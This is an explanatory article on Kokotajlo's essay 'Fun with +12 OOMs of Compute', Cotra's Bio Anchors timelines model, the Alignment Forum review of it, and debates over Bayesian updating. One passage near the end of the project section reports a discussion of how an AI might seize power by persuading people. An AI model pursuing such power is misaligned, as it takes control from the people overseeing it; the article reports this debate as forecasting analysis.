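# The 2021 Alignment Forum review of Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"

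## Kokotajlo's argument and the forecast it set out to change

In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay asking what AI developers could have built with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo, a philosopher then investigating AI forecasts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought they would very probably have built AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's. He argued that anyone who agreed should expect such AI years sooner than the leading forecast of the time implied. Later that month Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret published *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, an experiment in peer review for the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting advanced AI to do what people intend.

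Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and DeepMind used about 10^23 on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Numbers this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion.

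### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

The forecast Kokotajlo wanted to change came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute that transformative AI would need partly by comparison with brains and evolution, hence the usual short name, Bio Anchors. She announced it on the discussion site LessWrong on 18 September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". (Timelines are forecasts of when AI of some stated level will arrive.)

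Transformative AI (TAI) is AI of any design that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. When Cotra explained the report to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she quantified this as economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She also described two camps in the existing debate. One held that a computer as powerful as a brain was already cheap and TAI could come any day, while the other thought deep learning would never produce TAI and put it some 70 years off. She thought people knew too little to concentrate their forecasts at either extreme.

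She asked when some project could afford the compute to train a single model that would be transformative once people ran many copies of it, and used that date as a proxy for when TAI will arrive. TAI might come sooner, through a collection of specialised models, or later, if developers have the compute but lack the data.

The narrower question still has two parts: how much compute the training would take if developers had only the methods of 2020, and when anyone could pay for it. Cotra answered the part about compute with a spread of probability, which she called the requirements distribution. She took the human brain to perform something like 10^15 FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (a camera is worse than an eye on most measures), so she allowed a transformative model ten times that. For models resembling the neural networks of 2020, she then estimated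 the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a human processes in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, with a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to set them, with α at about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once, while a game of StarCraft may take ten minutes to produce a winner. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

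She split that range into three and added three anchors based more directly on biology. The medians here come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
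| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any of these anchors suggests. (Epoch AI lists the short and long horizons at 15% and 20%, but Cotra's own text gives the short one 20%, and her running totals leave 15% for the long one.) The three anchors that require the least compute, which are the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, add up to 35%. Adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%, somewhere close to 10^35 FLOP. This sum is crude because the curves overlap, but it locates the median and shows how much depends on the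 weights. Cotra told Filan that choosing them was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, and that almost all the criticism she had received was about them.

Cotra also lowered the probability that TAI would need relatively little compute. If AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would presumably have built TAI already, so she set the probability below that level to about zero, gradually discounted the values up to 10^27, and scaled up the rest in proportion. Removing a hypothesis and rescaling the others this way is called renormalising, and Kokotajlo's argument also relies on it.

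For the date, Cotra projected three trends. She had the price of computation halving every two and a half years or so, and spending on the largest training runs doubling every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The third trend was algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, and she had efficiency doubling every two to three years. (Taken together these rates were too slow, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts.) Leaving aside some caps on algorithmic progress, the pieces combine like this:

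P(TAI by year t) = R(C_t × A_t)

C_t is the most compute a project can buy in year t, and A_t is the factor by which methods have become more efficient since 2020. Their product is the effective compute. R(x) is the share of the requirements distribution at or below x. Suppose a project can buy 10^29 FLOP in some year and methods are ten times as efficient as in 2020. Effective compute is then 10^30 FLOP, and the chance of TAI by that year is R(10^30).

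Epoch AI reports that the calculation, run over the whole century, gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median falls in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra's 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the original figure for 2036 as roughly 15%.

### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo had read Bio Anchors many times and started several documents of objections to it. He found that most of his objections hardly changed the forecast date, but his disagreement about the requirements distribution changed it a great deal, so he wrote about that and dropped the rest.

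In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude faster. Memory, bandwidth and the other components of compute increase to match, a condition he added after publication. The deep-learning boom of the next five years still happens, but on the faster computers. DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar and GPT-3 instead of about 10^23, and typical academic and industrial projects use 10^32 instead of about 10^20.

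Kokotajlo's Question Two is how likely TAI would be, in that world, by the end of 2020. He meant it as a vivid way to ask how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the ideas of 2020. He asked readers to ignore side effects, such as the chance that so much compute would frighten people into caring more about safety. The two questions don't match exactly, because five years of trial and error on such machines is more generous than a single training run of 10^35 FLOP. But Cotra was also willing to count techniques that researchers could work out in a few years, so the difference is probably small.

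Kokotajlo thought most disagreement about timelines came down to whether developers can get TAI "just by throwing more compute at the problem". With unlimited compute the answer is trivially yes, since one could search through every possible design. The useful question is whether a large but not absurd amount would be enough, and he set that amount at 10^35 FLOP. This is also roughly the median of Cotra's requirements distribution, so her implied answer to Question Two is about 50%.

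His own answer was 90%. He sketched five projects that developers might try with the extra compute, from a giant game-playing network to a rerun of evolution, and could barely imagine a world in which none of them led to TAI. His "inside view", the estimate he reached from his own reasoning alone, was 99%. He took off nine points for unknown unknowns and for the judgement of people who disagreed with him.

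Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. With the ideas of 2020 and 12 more OOMs of compute, developers would very probably have produced TAI by the end of 2020 (Kokotajlo: 90%).
2. So there is about a 90% probability that TAI requires 10^35 FLOP or less, given the ideas of 2020.
3. Cotra's distribution has that probability at about 50%.
4. Someone who raises it should spread the added probability over all the amounts below 10^35 FLOP, in proportion to what Cotra already has there.
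5. Her projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress stand.
6. Therefore TAI is likelier at each level of compute that developers will pass on the way to 10^35 FLOP, and the median date is earlier than hers.

Kokotajlo's conclusion depends heavily on the rule about spreading the added probability in proportion, which the essay barely discusses. In the main text, the rule appears only as the words "all else equal". Without it the conclusion is much weaker, because a reader could accept Kokotajlo's 90%, put all the new probability just under 10^35 FLOP, and leave the forecast for the next two decades almost unchanged. Kokotajlo acknowledged this in his reply to Shimi and colleagues.

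### The arithmetic of footnote 18

In a footnote, Kokotajlo applies the rule to a reader who answers Question Two with 80%, a more cautious figure than his own. Cotra's curve puts 50% of its probability at or below 10^35 FLOP, so 30 percentage points have to move there from above that threshold. Kokotajlo does this by scaling up the part of the curve below the threshold while keeping its shape.

Now take the amount of compute at which Cotra's running total reaches 30%. Those 30 points are 60% of the 50 below the line, so they attract 60% of the 30 points that move, which is 18. Since 30 + 18 = 48, the old 30% mark becomes the 48% mark, very nearly the new median. More compactly, for any amount x up to 10^35 FLOP,

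new R(x) = (0.8 / 0.5) × old R(x) = 1.6 × old R(x)

Cotra's projections match each amount of compute to the year developers can first afford it, so the same factor applies to her probabilities by date. Reading her spreadsheet by eye, Kokotajlo found the 30% mark a bit after 2040 and the 50% mark a bit after 2050, so the median moves about ten years earlier. Her 15% chance of TAI by 2036 becomes 24%.

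Using Kokotajlo's own 90% makes surprisingly little further difference. The factor rises to 1.8, the old 30% mark becomes the 54% mark, and the chance by 2036 rises to 27%. Most of the shift comes from the initial move above 50%, so a reader who finds 90% overconfident can still arrive at a forecast near 2040.

Kokotajlo considered even the ten-year figure conservative. The method puts plenty of probability just below 10^35 FLOP and very little just above it, and nobody has grounds for such a sharp drop. A sensible curve would start to fall earlier, putting more probability on smaller amounts of compute and earlier dates. That may be why, in his reply to Shimi and colleagues, he put the median for the same 80% answer in the late 2030s.

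### The review

Shimi had started the review project on 16 February 2021 with *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, where he asked how to write a good and useful review of a technical post on the Alignment Forum and said he didn't know. People there, including him, tended to comment on whatever was close to their own research. In more established fields, a good peer review could improve the work, lend it some prestige and help others navigate the field. He, Collman and Perret (known on LessWrong as Gyrodiot) planned to review a range of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and develop guidelines that an official process might eventually use. Members of the LessWrong team supported the idea, but the project was unofficial.

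Kokotajlo first suggested one of his more technical posts, a rebuttal of a well-known argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, because adamShimi had asked for technical material. He then recommended his +12 OOMs essay, which he called his most important on timelines and which had received less feedback than he expected. When asked to choose, he said he cared more about feedback on the essay because more decisions depended on it, though he worried that something so "fuzzy" would suit the reviewers less well.

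Shimi wrote the review and the other two approved it, with a warning that it would lean towards his perspective. The three also admitted that none of them had studied Cotra's report in detail and that they had looked only briefly at its hardware forecasts. This matters because Kokotajlo relies entirely on her model to get from Question Two to a date.

Shimi and colleagues found the five imagined projects worrying and broadly agreed that they justified shifting probability from above 10^35 FLOP down towards that figure. But they thought the essay assumed that developers could soon obtain 12 more OOMs of compute. They found no defence of this assumption and concluded that they could not be confident how the essay applied to the field. Kokotajlo thanked them and replied that he had not assumed this.

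## Would the five imagined projects have produced transformative AI?

Kokotajlo could be 90% confident without being confident in any single one of his five projects. If each had a 40% chance of producing TAI, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But they aren't independent. Two of the projects need neural networks to keep improving as they grow, so both could fail if that improvement stopped. Readers could also add projects of their own, which would raise the probability. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger suggested spending the compute on a search for better learning algorithms.

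### OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7)

OmegaStar is an enlarged version of AlphaStar, which has about 10^8 parameters, roughly a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo makes it ten million times bigger, about the size of a human brain. Larger models tend to need less data to reach a given skill level, so he estimates that OmegaStar would match AlphaStar at StarCraft for at most 10^30 FLOP. He then gives it the same amount of training on each of the 30,000 games in the library of Steam, an online shop. This takes about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34, a tenth of the budget. With the rest, OmegaStar learns to predict the next word of everything on the internet and the hidden parts of images and videos, and it chats with billions of people.

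A machine with 30,000 separate skills would not transform an economy. Kokotajlo hopes OmegaStar would pick up general skills through transfer learning, in which practice on some tasks improves performance on others, but he offers this in the essay only as a "maybe". When a reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how such a system would be transformative, Kokotajlo answered that both OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan and to understand their own situation. He expected them to automate a significant part of the economy and speed up AI research. In a footnote, he reported that some of the people he consulted worried that the learning signal would fade as it passed through such a large game-playing network, leaving it worse than a small one.

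Amp(GPT-7) begins with a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3. It has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points drawn from the world's text, audio and video. Both figures are almost 6 OOMs above GPT-3's. According to the trends of 2020, an increase of only 4 OOMs would be enough for near-optimal text prediction. Kokotajlo estimates that the project would take about 10^34 FLOP.

"Amp" stands for amplification. The public writes a library of functions, each of which is a prompt that gets GPT-7 to do one small job, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones. Bigger functions call smaller ones. A fact-checking function might extract the claims from a text, write a search query for each and compare the results. An article-writing function might call the fact-checker. Developers train GPT-7 further on examples until it can choose functions and write new ones. Eventually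 the "bureaucracy" of calls runs as an agent that takes in news, writes notes to its future self, and makes and carries out plans.

Kokotajlo then evolves these bureaucracies. He runs 50,000 of them for 10^8 function calls each, copies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 FLOP ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A commenter found two problems with this calculation. It uses six FLOP per parameter, which is the figure for training, but running a model takes only two. It also counts only one token (a word or piece of a word) per call, but a useful call needs many. Kokotajlo thanked the commenter for catching the error. The second problem matters much more. At 1,000 tokens per call, his compute would cover only about 1/300 of the evolution he describes.

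### Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is meant to work even if today's neural networks lack something essential. Developers build a virtual planet and evolve intelligent creatures on it. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, letting big brains run on little energy, and selecting for intelligence directly, for instance with monoliths that dispense food to creatures that solve puzzles. He estimates that the head start would save one or two OOMs, but he doesn't estimate the savings from the other shortcuts, which have to provide the remaining four or five.

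Skunkworks uses half of the 12 OOMs for more detailed engineering simulations and half for an evolutionary search that tries 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations. NASA had already flown antennas designed by such a search. In tests, a pair of these antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. Kokotajlo hoped for something like nanomachines but wrote that he was "not sure" the project would be a big deal. A reader who worked in aerospace pointed out that engineers often lack experimental data that compute can't supply, such as data on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine the project.

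In Neuromorph, developers scan a human brain, build a simulation that resembles the scan, and fill in whatever the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible details. Kokotajlo's chosen neuron model requires 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, or about 10^17 for a whole brain. Running one brain for a simulated year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, with a search adjusting the unknown details each generation. He thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five projects to work, though still more likely than not.

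### The objections

Shimi and colleagues found the scenarios worrying but complained that Kokotajlo had left too much of the argument in his references. They thought the scenarios tended to read as a claim that any technique becomes transformative with a bigger model and all the data in existence. One of their examples was AlphaStar's reward function, the rule that turns play into a score for training. StarCraft ends in a win or a loss, which software can check, but many games have no such result. If people must judge the play instead, they become a bottleneck, and the reviewers wanted the essay to discuss this. Their other example was GPT-7, which Kokotajlo needs to be good at the tasks that matter and not merely at predicting text. The reasoning was in a linked post that extrapolated the performance of GPT models, so readers had to know it already or reconstruct it.

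In a later LessWrong review, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected more bluntly that the examples describe inputs and leave the reader to supply the outcomes. Skunkworks, for instance, was in this view little more than the remark that more compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. To show that readers have no way to judge whether the numbers in Amp(GPT-7) are large enough, nostalgebraist scaled the project down to GPT-3's training budget. That budget would cover about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations, each running for one "subjective day", or about 100,000 calls. (The review gives 10,000 at one point, but only the larger figure fits the budget.) Nostalgebraist noted that nobody had bothered to do this with GPT-3, and asked why 50,000 generations should be enough if 1,600 are too few to be interesting, and what they would be enough for.

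Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued more for the outcomes, but the post was already long, and he had hoped that readers would object to particular designs. He was also uneasy about arguing in public that a sketch of a powerful AI would work. The case he had in mind relied on measured trends in how models improve with size, and on Amp's combination of neural networks with the strengths of ordinary software. That case is decent for GPT-7 itself, since trends did connect its size to its performance, but it is much weaker for the evolutionary search, because there was no similar trend for successive generations of bureaucracies.

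Kokotajlo was surprised that early respondents to the essay's poll all agreed with him. After finding people who disagreed, he listed ways 12 OOMs could fall short. The first was that the scaling trends might break. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that they would level off within 6 OOMs, in which case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail, and so would OmegaStar.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went after Neuromorph with a calculation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Simulating it for a day, with 100 generations of 100 worms, takes

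302 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 86,400 × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

which cost about $3 at the time. So why had nobody produced a working worm? Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate, neuron for neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons with the same connections, so its genes can specify each one, whereas the human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain and must rely on learning. Shah found this possible but noted that even a hundredfold difficulty would raise the bill only to $300. He expected the project to run aground on unspecified details, such as how neurons connect and how inputs reach them: a few guesses would produce gibberish, and a search through all the options would exhaust the budget. Neither of them wanted to read the worm literature to settle the matter. Shah's objection applies only to copies of the brain and leaves OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) untouched, but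 he also had a broader doubt, which he took from Cotra's report: matching something as expensive as the brain could well take more than 12 OOMs.

A commenter on the review objected to OmegaStar, arguing that a game of StarCraft takes thousands of actions, while seizing power in the real world would take a plan of billions, along with control of robots or at least a detailed model of physical surroundings. The extra OOMs for both would push the requirement back up towards Cotra's estimates. This is a more concrete version of her uncertainty about horizon length. Kokotajlo answered that transfer from many short games would provide most of the long-range planning "for free", and that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do. The commenter remained doubtful about an AI takeover by 2030 but thought the case for "something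 crazy happening" by then was strong. TAI doesn't require a takeover, since an AI can transform an economy without one, so the objection is weaker against Question Two than against the fear of takeover behind it.

### What developers have built since

Of the five projects, Amp(GPT-7) most closely resembles systems that already exist. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that ran on a Google DeepMind language model and were told only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. Each agent acted by writing a short program and reading its text output. Nobody gave them roles or a strategy. They divided up the work in the first 15 minutes, kept notes in a shared memory and wrote 42 helper functions. After 19 minutes, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting commands, and all four went on to use a function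 containing the fix, in a total of 655 later programs. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 2,783 programs.

The team has most of the features of Kokotajlo's bureaucracy, including the growing library and the notes to a future self. The scale is also similar. The team made about 24,000 model calls and handled about 140 million tokens, excluding cached text, at a list price of about $520. Kokotajlo calculated that a single bureaucracy would handle 100 million tokens. But the model behind the team took far less than 10^34 FLOP to train, and the team didn't have to be evolved over 50,000 generations. The part of Amp(GPT-7) that used most of the compute budget, and that nostalgebraist found hardest to connect to any outcome, was unnecessary for this much teamwork.

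The run also bears on the objection about long plans. The median program lasted 33.5 seconds, so the agents combined short pieces of work into a plan of more than a day, much as Kokotajlo had imagined. But Minecraft is an easy test. The model had read a great deal about the game, the difficulty was set to Easy, and the programs reported blocks hidden behind solid rock. Unlike an economy, the game also has a well-known list of thirteen steps that leads to the end. The agents died 605 times, and Faldor and colleagues describe only one run.

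OmegaStar has no real counterpart. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat mastering one game and transferring skills to another as separate achievements, and place AlphaStar with the first. Developers have made progress on transfer with much smaller systems. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model that learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On games it had never seen, it did up to 52% better than models trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports scores near or above human level on most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, counting the best of five attempts. So the transfer Kokotajlo hoped for does occur, but it falls well short of mastery. On the benchmark in *Game2Player* (2026), the strongest commercial models get about 60% of the way through their tasks. These results don't refute OmegaStar, because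 nobody has trained a game player with anything like 10^34 FLOP.

The most informative of these systems comes from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo's OmegaStar starts with games and adds language, but the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, started with a language model and trained it to play ten games and research environments from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. The reviewers' worry about rewards proved well founded, because the team had to write many of the success checks by hand, often by detecting text on the screen, and paid people to propose tasks and judge results. In later experiments, a second language model set the tasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 instead.

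Before its game training, the small language model behind *SIMA 2* succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks, and a larger one at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. After training, the small model came close to experienced human players. In *Game2Player*, training on gameplay roughly doubled the progress of two small models without making them any bigger. Scaling up text and image prediction had not been enough to teach these models to play. But the game training used imitation and reinforcement learning (training by reward), which were both old ideas by 2020 and which DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. The results therefore weaken the case for a giant GPT on its own, but hardly affect the case for OmegaStar, which trains on games from the start.

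Even the model that scores attempts is hard to call a new idea, because Kokotajlo's library for GPT-7 already included a function that reads a text and rates it from 0 to 10. Developers in 2020 lacked a model good enough to make the ratings useful, and building one took more compute and years of improvements in training methods. None of these papers trains a model with 2020 methods and 2026 compute, which is the comparison that would separate the effects of compute and methods.

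## Does the argument need 12 more orders of magnitude to arrive soon?

Neither Kokotajlo nor his reviewers expected developers to get 12 more OOMs of compute any time soon, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Shimi and colleagues held that the essay could shorten timelines only if such an increase was plausible in the near future. Kokotajlo hadn't defended that premise or summarised anyone else's defence of it, and they found it counterintuitive enough to put the burden of proof on him. They also suspected a contradiction, because Kokotajlo was trying to show that developers could reach TAI by scaling up, without new ideas, yet most of the hardware gains the reviewers had noticed in Cotra's report depended on breakthroughs in technologies that didn't yet work at scale.

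The reviewers added that the essay might even lengthen some people's timelines if nobody could defend the premise. Someone who learns that the most convincing routes to TAI require 10^35 FLOP, but sees no prospect of that much compute, could conclude that TAI is a long way off. So the reviewers asked for an argument that 12 OOMs were attainable or, failing that, for scenarios that used a smaller increase.

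Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't assumed the premise and didn't expect 12 more OOMs, "or anywhere close, anytime soon". He used the large number to learn about smaller ones. Anyone who becomes confident that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for TAI should also think 10^29 more likely to be enough than they did before, and 10^29 is only 6 OOMs above the largest projects of 2020. He expected developers to cover that distance. In a comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he wrote that he was "quite confident" TAI would arrive by 2030 if 6 more OOMs were enough with the ideas of 2020, and he thought the same was probably true of 8.

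The reviewers' objection therefore fails as published. Cotra's model requires a probability for every amount of compute, and 10^35 FLOP is one point on that curve. The probabilities for smaller amounts matter even if nobody reaches 10^35 FLOP.

When Shimi reread the essay, he found that he had misread "by the 10^35 mark" as "at the 10^35 mark", partly because of the number in the title. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie by that mark. The review's summary correctly puts most of the probability at that point "or before", but the reviewers later write of moving probability only to somewhere near the mark. Shimi still thought a version of the problem remained. All five projects needed something like 10^35 FLOP, so they gave him a reason to think that 12 OOMs would be enough, but no reason to change his mind about whether 6 would be.

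### Dollars, a bridge and two coins

Shimi explained the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose Kokotajlo shows how to make a product with 10^12 dollars. Shimi asked why that should change anyone's mind about making it with 10^6 dollars. If the method also works with 10^6 dollars, Kokotajlo should describe it at that budget, and if it doesn't, he has no evidence about the cheaper case.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Someone hears that a bridge is being built near his hometown and tries to guess how much steel it will take. She knows little about bridges, so her guesses range from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then she looks up the longest bridge in the world, which took 450,000 tons. The local bridge almost certainly won't need more than that, so she has to move all the probability she had on larger amounts. She should spread it over all the remaining amounts, not just the 10^4 and 10^5 tons closest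 to the record, so 10^2 and 10^3 become likelier too. If she had started with equal probability on each of the eight powers of ten, her probability for the two smallest would rise from 25% to 50%, even though she had learned nothing about small bridges.

Shimi agreed that updating works this way, but he had a more complicated model in mind, with several routes to TAI, each with its own spread of dates and chance of coming first. Someone who doubted the route through existing methods might read the essay and revise the dates for that route, but leave its chance of coming first unchanged. This isn't quite right, because that chance must rise if the route's dates move earlier and the other routes' dates stay the same. But the rise could be small, and the effect on the overall forecast could also be small for someone who expects a different route to come first.

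Collman raised a better objection, using a game with two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. At the start, the probabilities of the three scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. The player then sees that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Renormalising would give probabilities of 67% and 33% for scores of 1 and 2, but the correct probabilities are 50% each. Seeing the second coin doesn't change the probability that the first landed heads, so the 25% from a score of 3 all goes to a score of 2.

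In the AI case, the first coin might stand for some unforeseen effect that makes TAI possible with little compute, and the second for whether existing methods work when developers scale them up far enough. Kokotajlo's essay is about the second coin. A reader could find it entirely convincing without changing their probability that a small increase in compute will be enough.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the second coin also rules out one of the two ways to score 1, heads followed by tails. So the player is still deleting cases and renormalising, but with four cases instead of three. Collman agreed. But renormalising correctly then requires knowing which of the finer cases the evidence rules out. The bridge example hides this problem because the woman in it knows nothing about bridges.

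The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant's door still has a one-third chance of hiding the prize, and the other closed door now has a two-thirds chance, because the host was never going to open the contestant's door or reveal the prize. Renormalising ignores this and gives each closed door a half. Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that naive updating can go wrong when it ignores the procedure that produced the information, and they show that the condition under which it works holds "rather infrequently".

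### How much likelier does a small increase become?

The general rule covers both the bridge and the coins. Let T_k be the hypothesis that TAI takes k more OOMs with the ideas of 2020, and let e be the evidence, here the discovery that the essay makes a good case for 12. Then

P(T_k | e) = P(T_k) × P(e | T_k) / P(e)

The new probability of T_k is proportional to its old probability times the chance of this evidence if T_k is true. Dividing by P(e), the overall chance of the evidence, makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the underlying principle conditionalization. Renormalising is the special case in which the evidence is equally likely under every surviving hypothesis.

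A reader who ends up at 80% isn't certain that 12 OOMs would be enough, so she needs the version that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. It too depends on a condition, which *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) calls "Rigidity": the reader's conditional beliefs must stay the same. The relevant belief here is how likely 6 OOMs are to be enough, given that 12 are. If reading the essay doesn't change it, Kokotajlo's proportional rule is correct. Collman in effect claims that this probability goes down for many readers.

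In a hypothetical example, a reader starts with a 20% probability that TAI takes 0 to 6 more OOMs of compute, 30% that it takes 7 to 12, and 50% that it takes more than 12. The essay persuades her to raise her probability for 12 or fewer from 50% to 80%.

| OOMs that TAI takes | Before | Renormalising | Mostly unforeseen effects | No change for small increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 20% | 32% | 24% | 20% |
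| 7 to 12 | 30% | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| More than 12 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column is right only if she is twice as likely to find a good case for 12 OOMs in a world where TAI takes 7 to 12 as in a world where it takes 6 or fewer. As the coins show, this can happen because Kokotajlo's straightforward projects might still be hopeless in a world where some unforeseen effect lets TAI be built with little compute. The result is surprising because 10^35 FLOP is certainly enough if 10^29 is, so the case for 12 ought to look at least as good when TAI takes 6 or fewer.

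Collman's own view was less extreme and resembles the previous column. He guessed, off the top of his head, that 80% of his probability for TAI within 4 OOMs came from effects he hadn't thought of, and 20% from developers doing the obvious things on a larger scale. The essay gave him a reason to raise only the second part. In the illustration, that split leaves 16 of the 20 points unchanged and raises the other 4 by the same factor as the 7-to-12 range, for a total of about 24%. Collman was confident that the right answer for most readers lay between renormalising and no change, but he wasn't confident where.

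He added that the unforeseen effect could come from existing methods becoming more efficient as they grow, rather than from a new idea. For instance, large models might get better at learning. Such gains are disproportionately common in scenarios where 6 OOMs are enough. But people who imagine these scenarios already think TAI is very unlikely to need more than 12 OOMs in them, so the essay can't lower that probability much further.

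The same arithmetic applies to the reviewers' worry about longer timelines. The 20% for small increases would fall only if the evidence was less likely in those worlds than it was overall. That could happen if Kokotajlo had written about 12 OOMs because he couldn't make a case for 6. He acknowledged that his choice was "suspicious" in this way, but told Shimi that he had good reasons for it. He later explained one of them to nostalgebraist, saying that he was uneasy about publishing such designs and so had been careful to aim at 12 OOMs and not 6. If readers accept that explanation, the choice of number is little evidence about 6 OOMs. But the calculations do bear on it. With 10^29 FLOP, for instance, Crystal Nights would have to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution, rather than a million times.

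Kokotajlo eventually conceded that readers know something about how his evidence bears on different amounts of compute. Renormalising therefore needs an argument, and he offered two. The first was that his essay hadn't discussed increases below 7 OOMs, so it would be odd if it counted specifically against them. Collman didn't find this odd, because the second coin removes half the ways to score 1 even though it has no connection to the first coin.

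The second argument is better. The case that 12 OOMs would be enough is almost as strong for 11, and only slightly weaker still for 10. If 10 would probably be enough, the evidence counts against needing 11 or 12 as well as against needing more, and the probability of needing fewer than 7 should rise by even more than renormalising would raise it. Collman agreed entirely about 11 and 12, but he still expected more of the added probability to go to something like 5 to 8 OOMs than to 1 to 4. Kokotajlo said they were "sort of arguing in circles" and suggested a call.

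Kokotajlo thought he could have written similar essays about 9 and 6 OOMs, each somewhat less plausible than the last. He suggested that someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough should give at least 50% for 9 and 25% for 6. By his figures, some of the projects scale down better than others. At 10^29 FLOP, Neuromorph could still run 100 generations of 100 simulated brains, compared with 100,000 of each in the full version. OmegaStar would be hard to run, because StarCraft alone could take up to ten times that much compute. Text prediction scales down best. In a footnote, Kokotajlo cited an estimate by Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on drafts, that models would match human error rates on the relevant benchmarks at about 10^27 FLOP if progress continued, or 10^30 on one of them if it slowed. Shimi wanted this kind of evidence about smaller increases, but it concerns only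 a narrow skill.

### The argument against a steep curve

Kokotajlo had a second defence that didn't depend on how anyone updates. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that TAI takes 12 OOMs or fewer, but only a 20% chance that it takes 6 or fewer. She must then put 60% between 7 and 12 OOMs, and 20% on everything above. Kokotajlo drew the curve as charitably as he could for someone who "really really" didn't want to believe in short timelines, and it still rose steeply and then dropped abruptly. He asked why anyone would be so much more confident that TAI takes 11 OOMs than that it takes 13, since he thought people knew too little about AI to draw such a distinction.

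Shimi replied that the cliff made sense because, with 12 more OOMs, developers could use practically all the compute they wanted. If they still failed, something fundamental must be wrong with the approach, and a thirteenth OOM probably wouldn't fix it. He admitted that the reasoning felt weird and "might be completely wrong".

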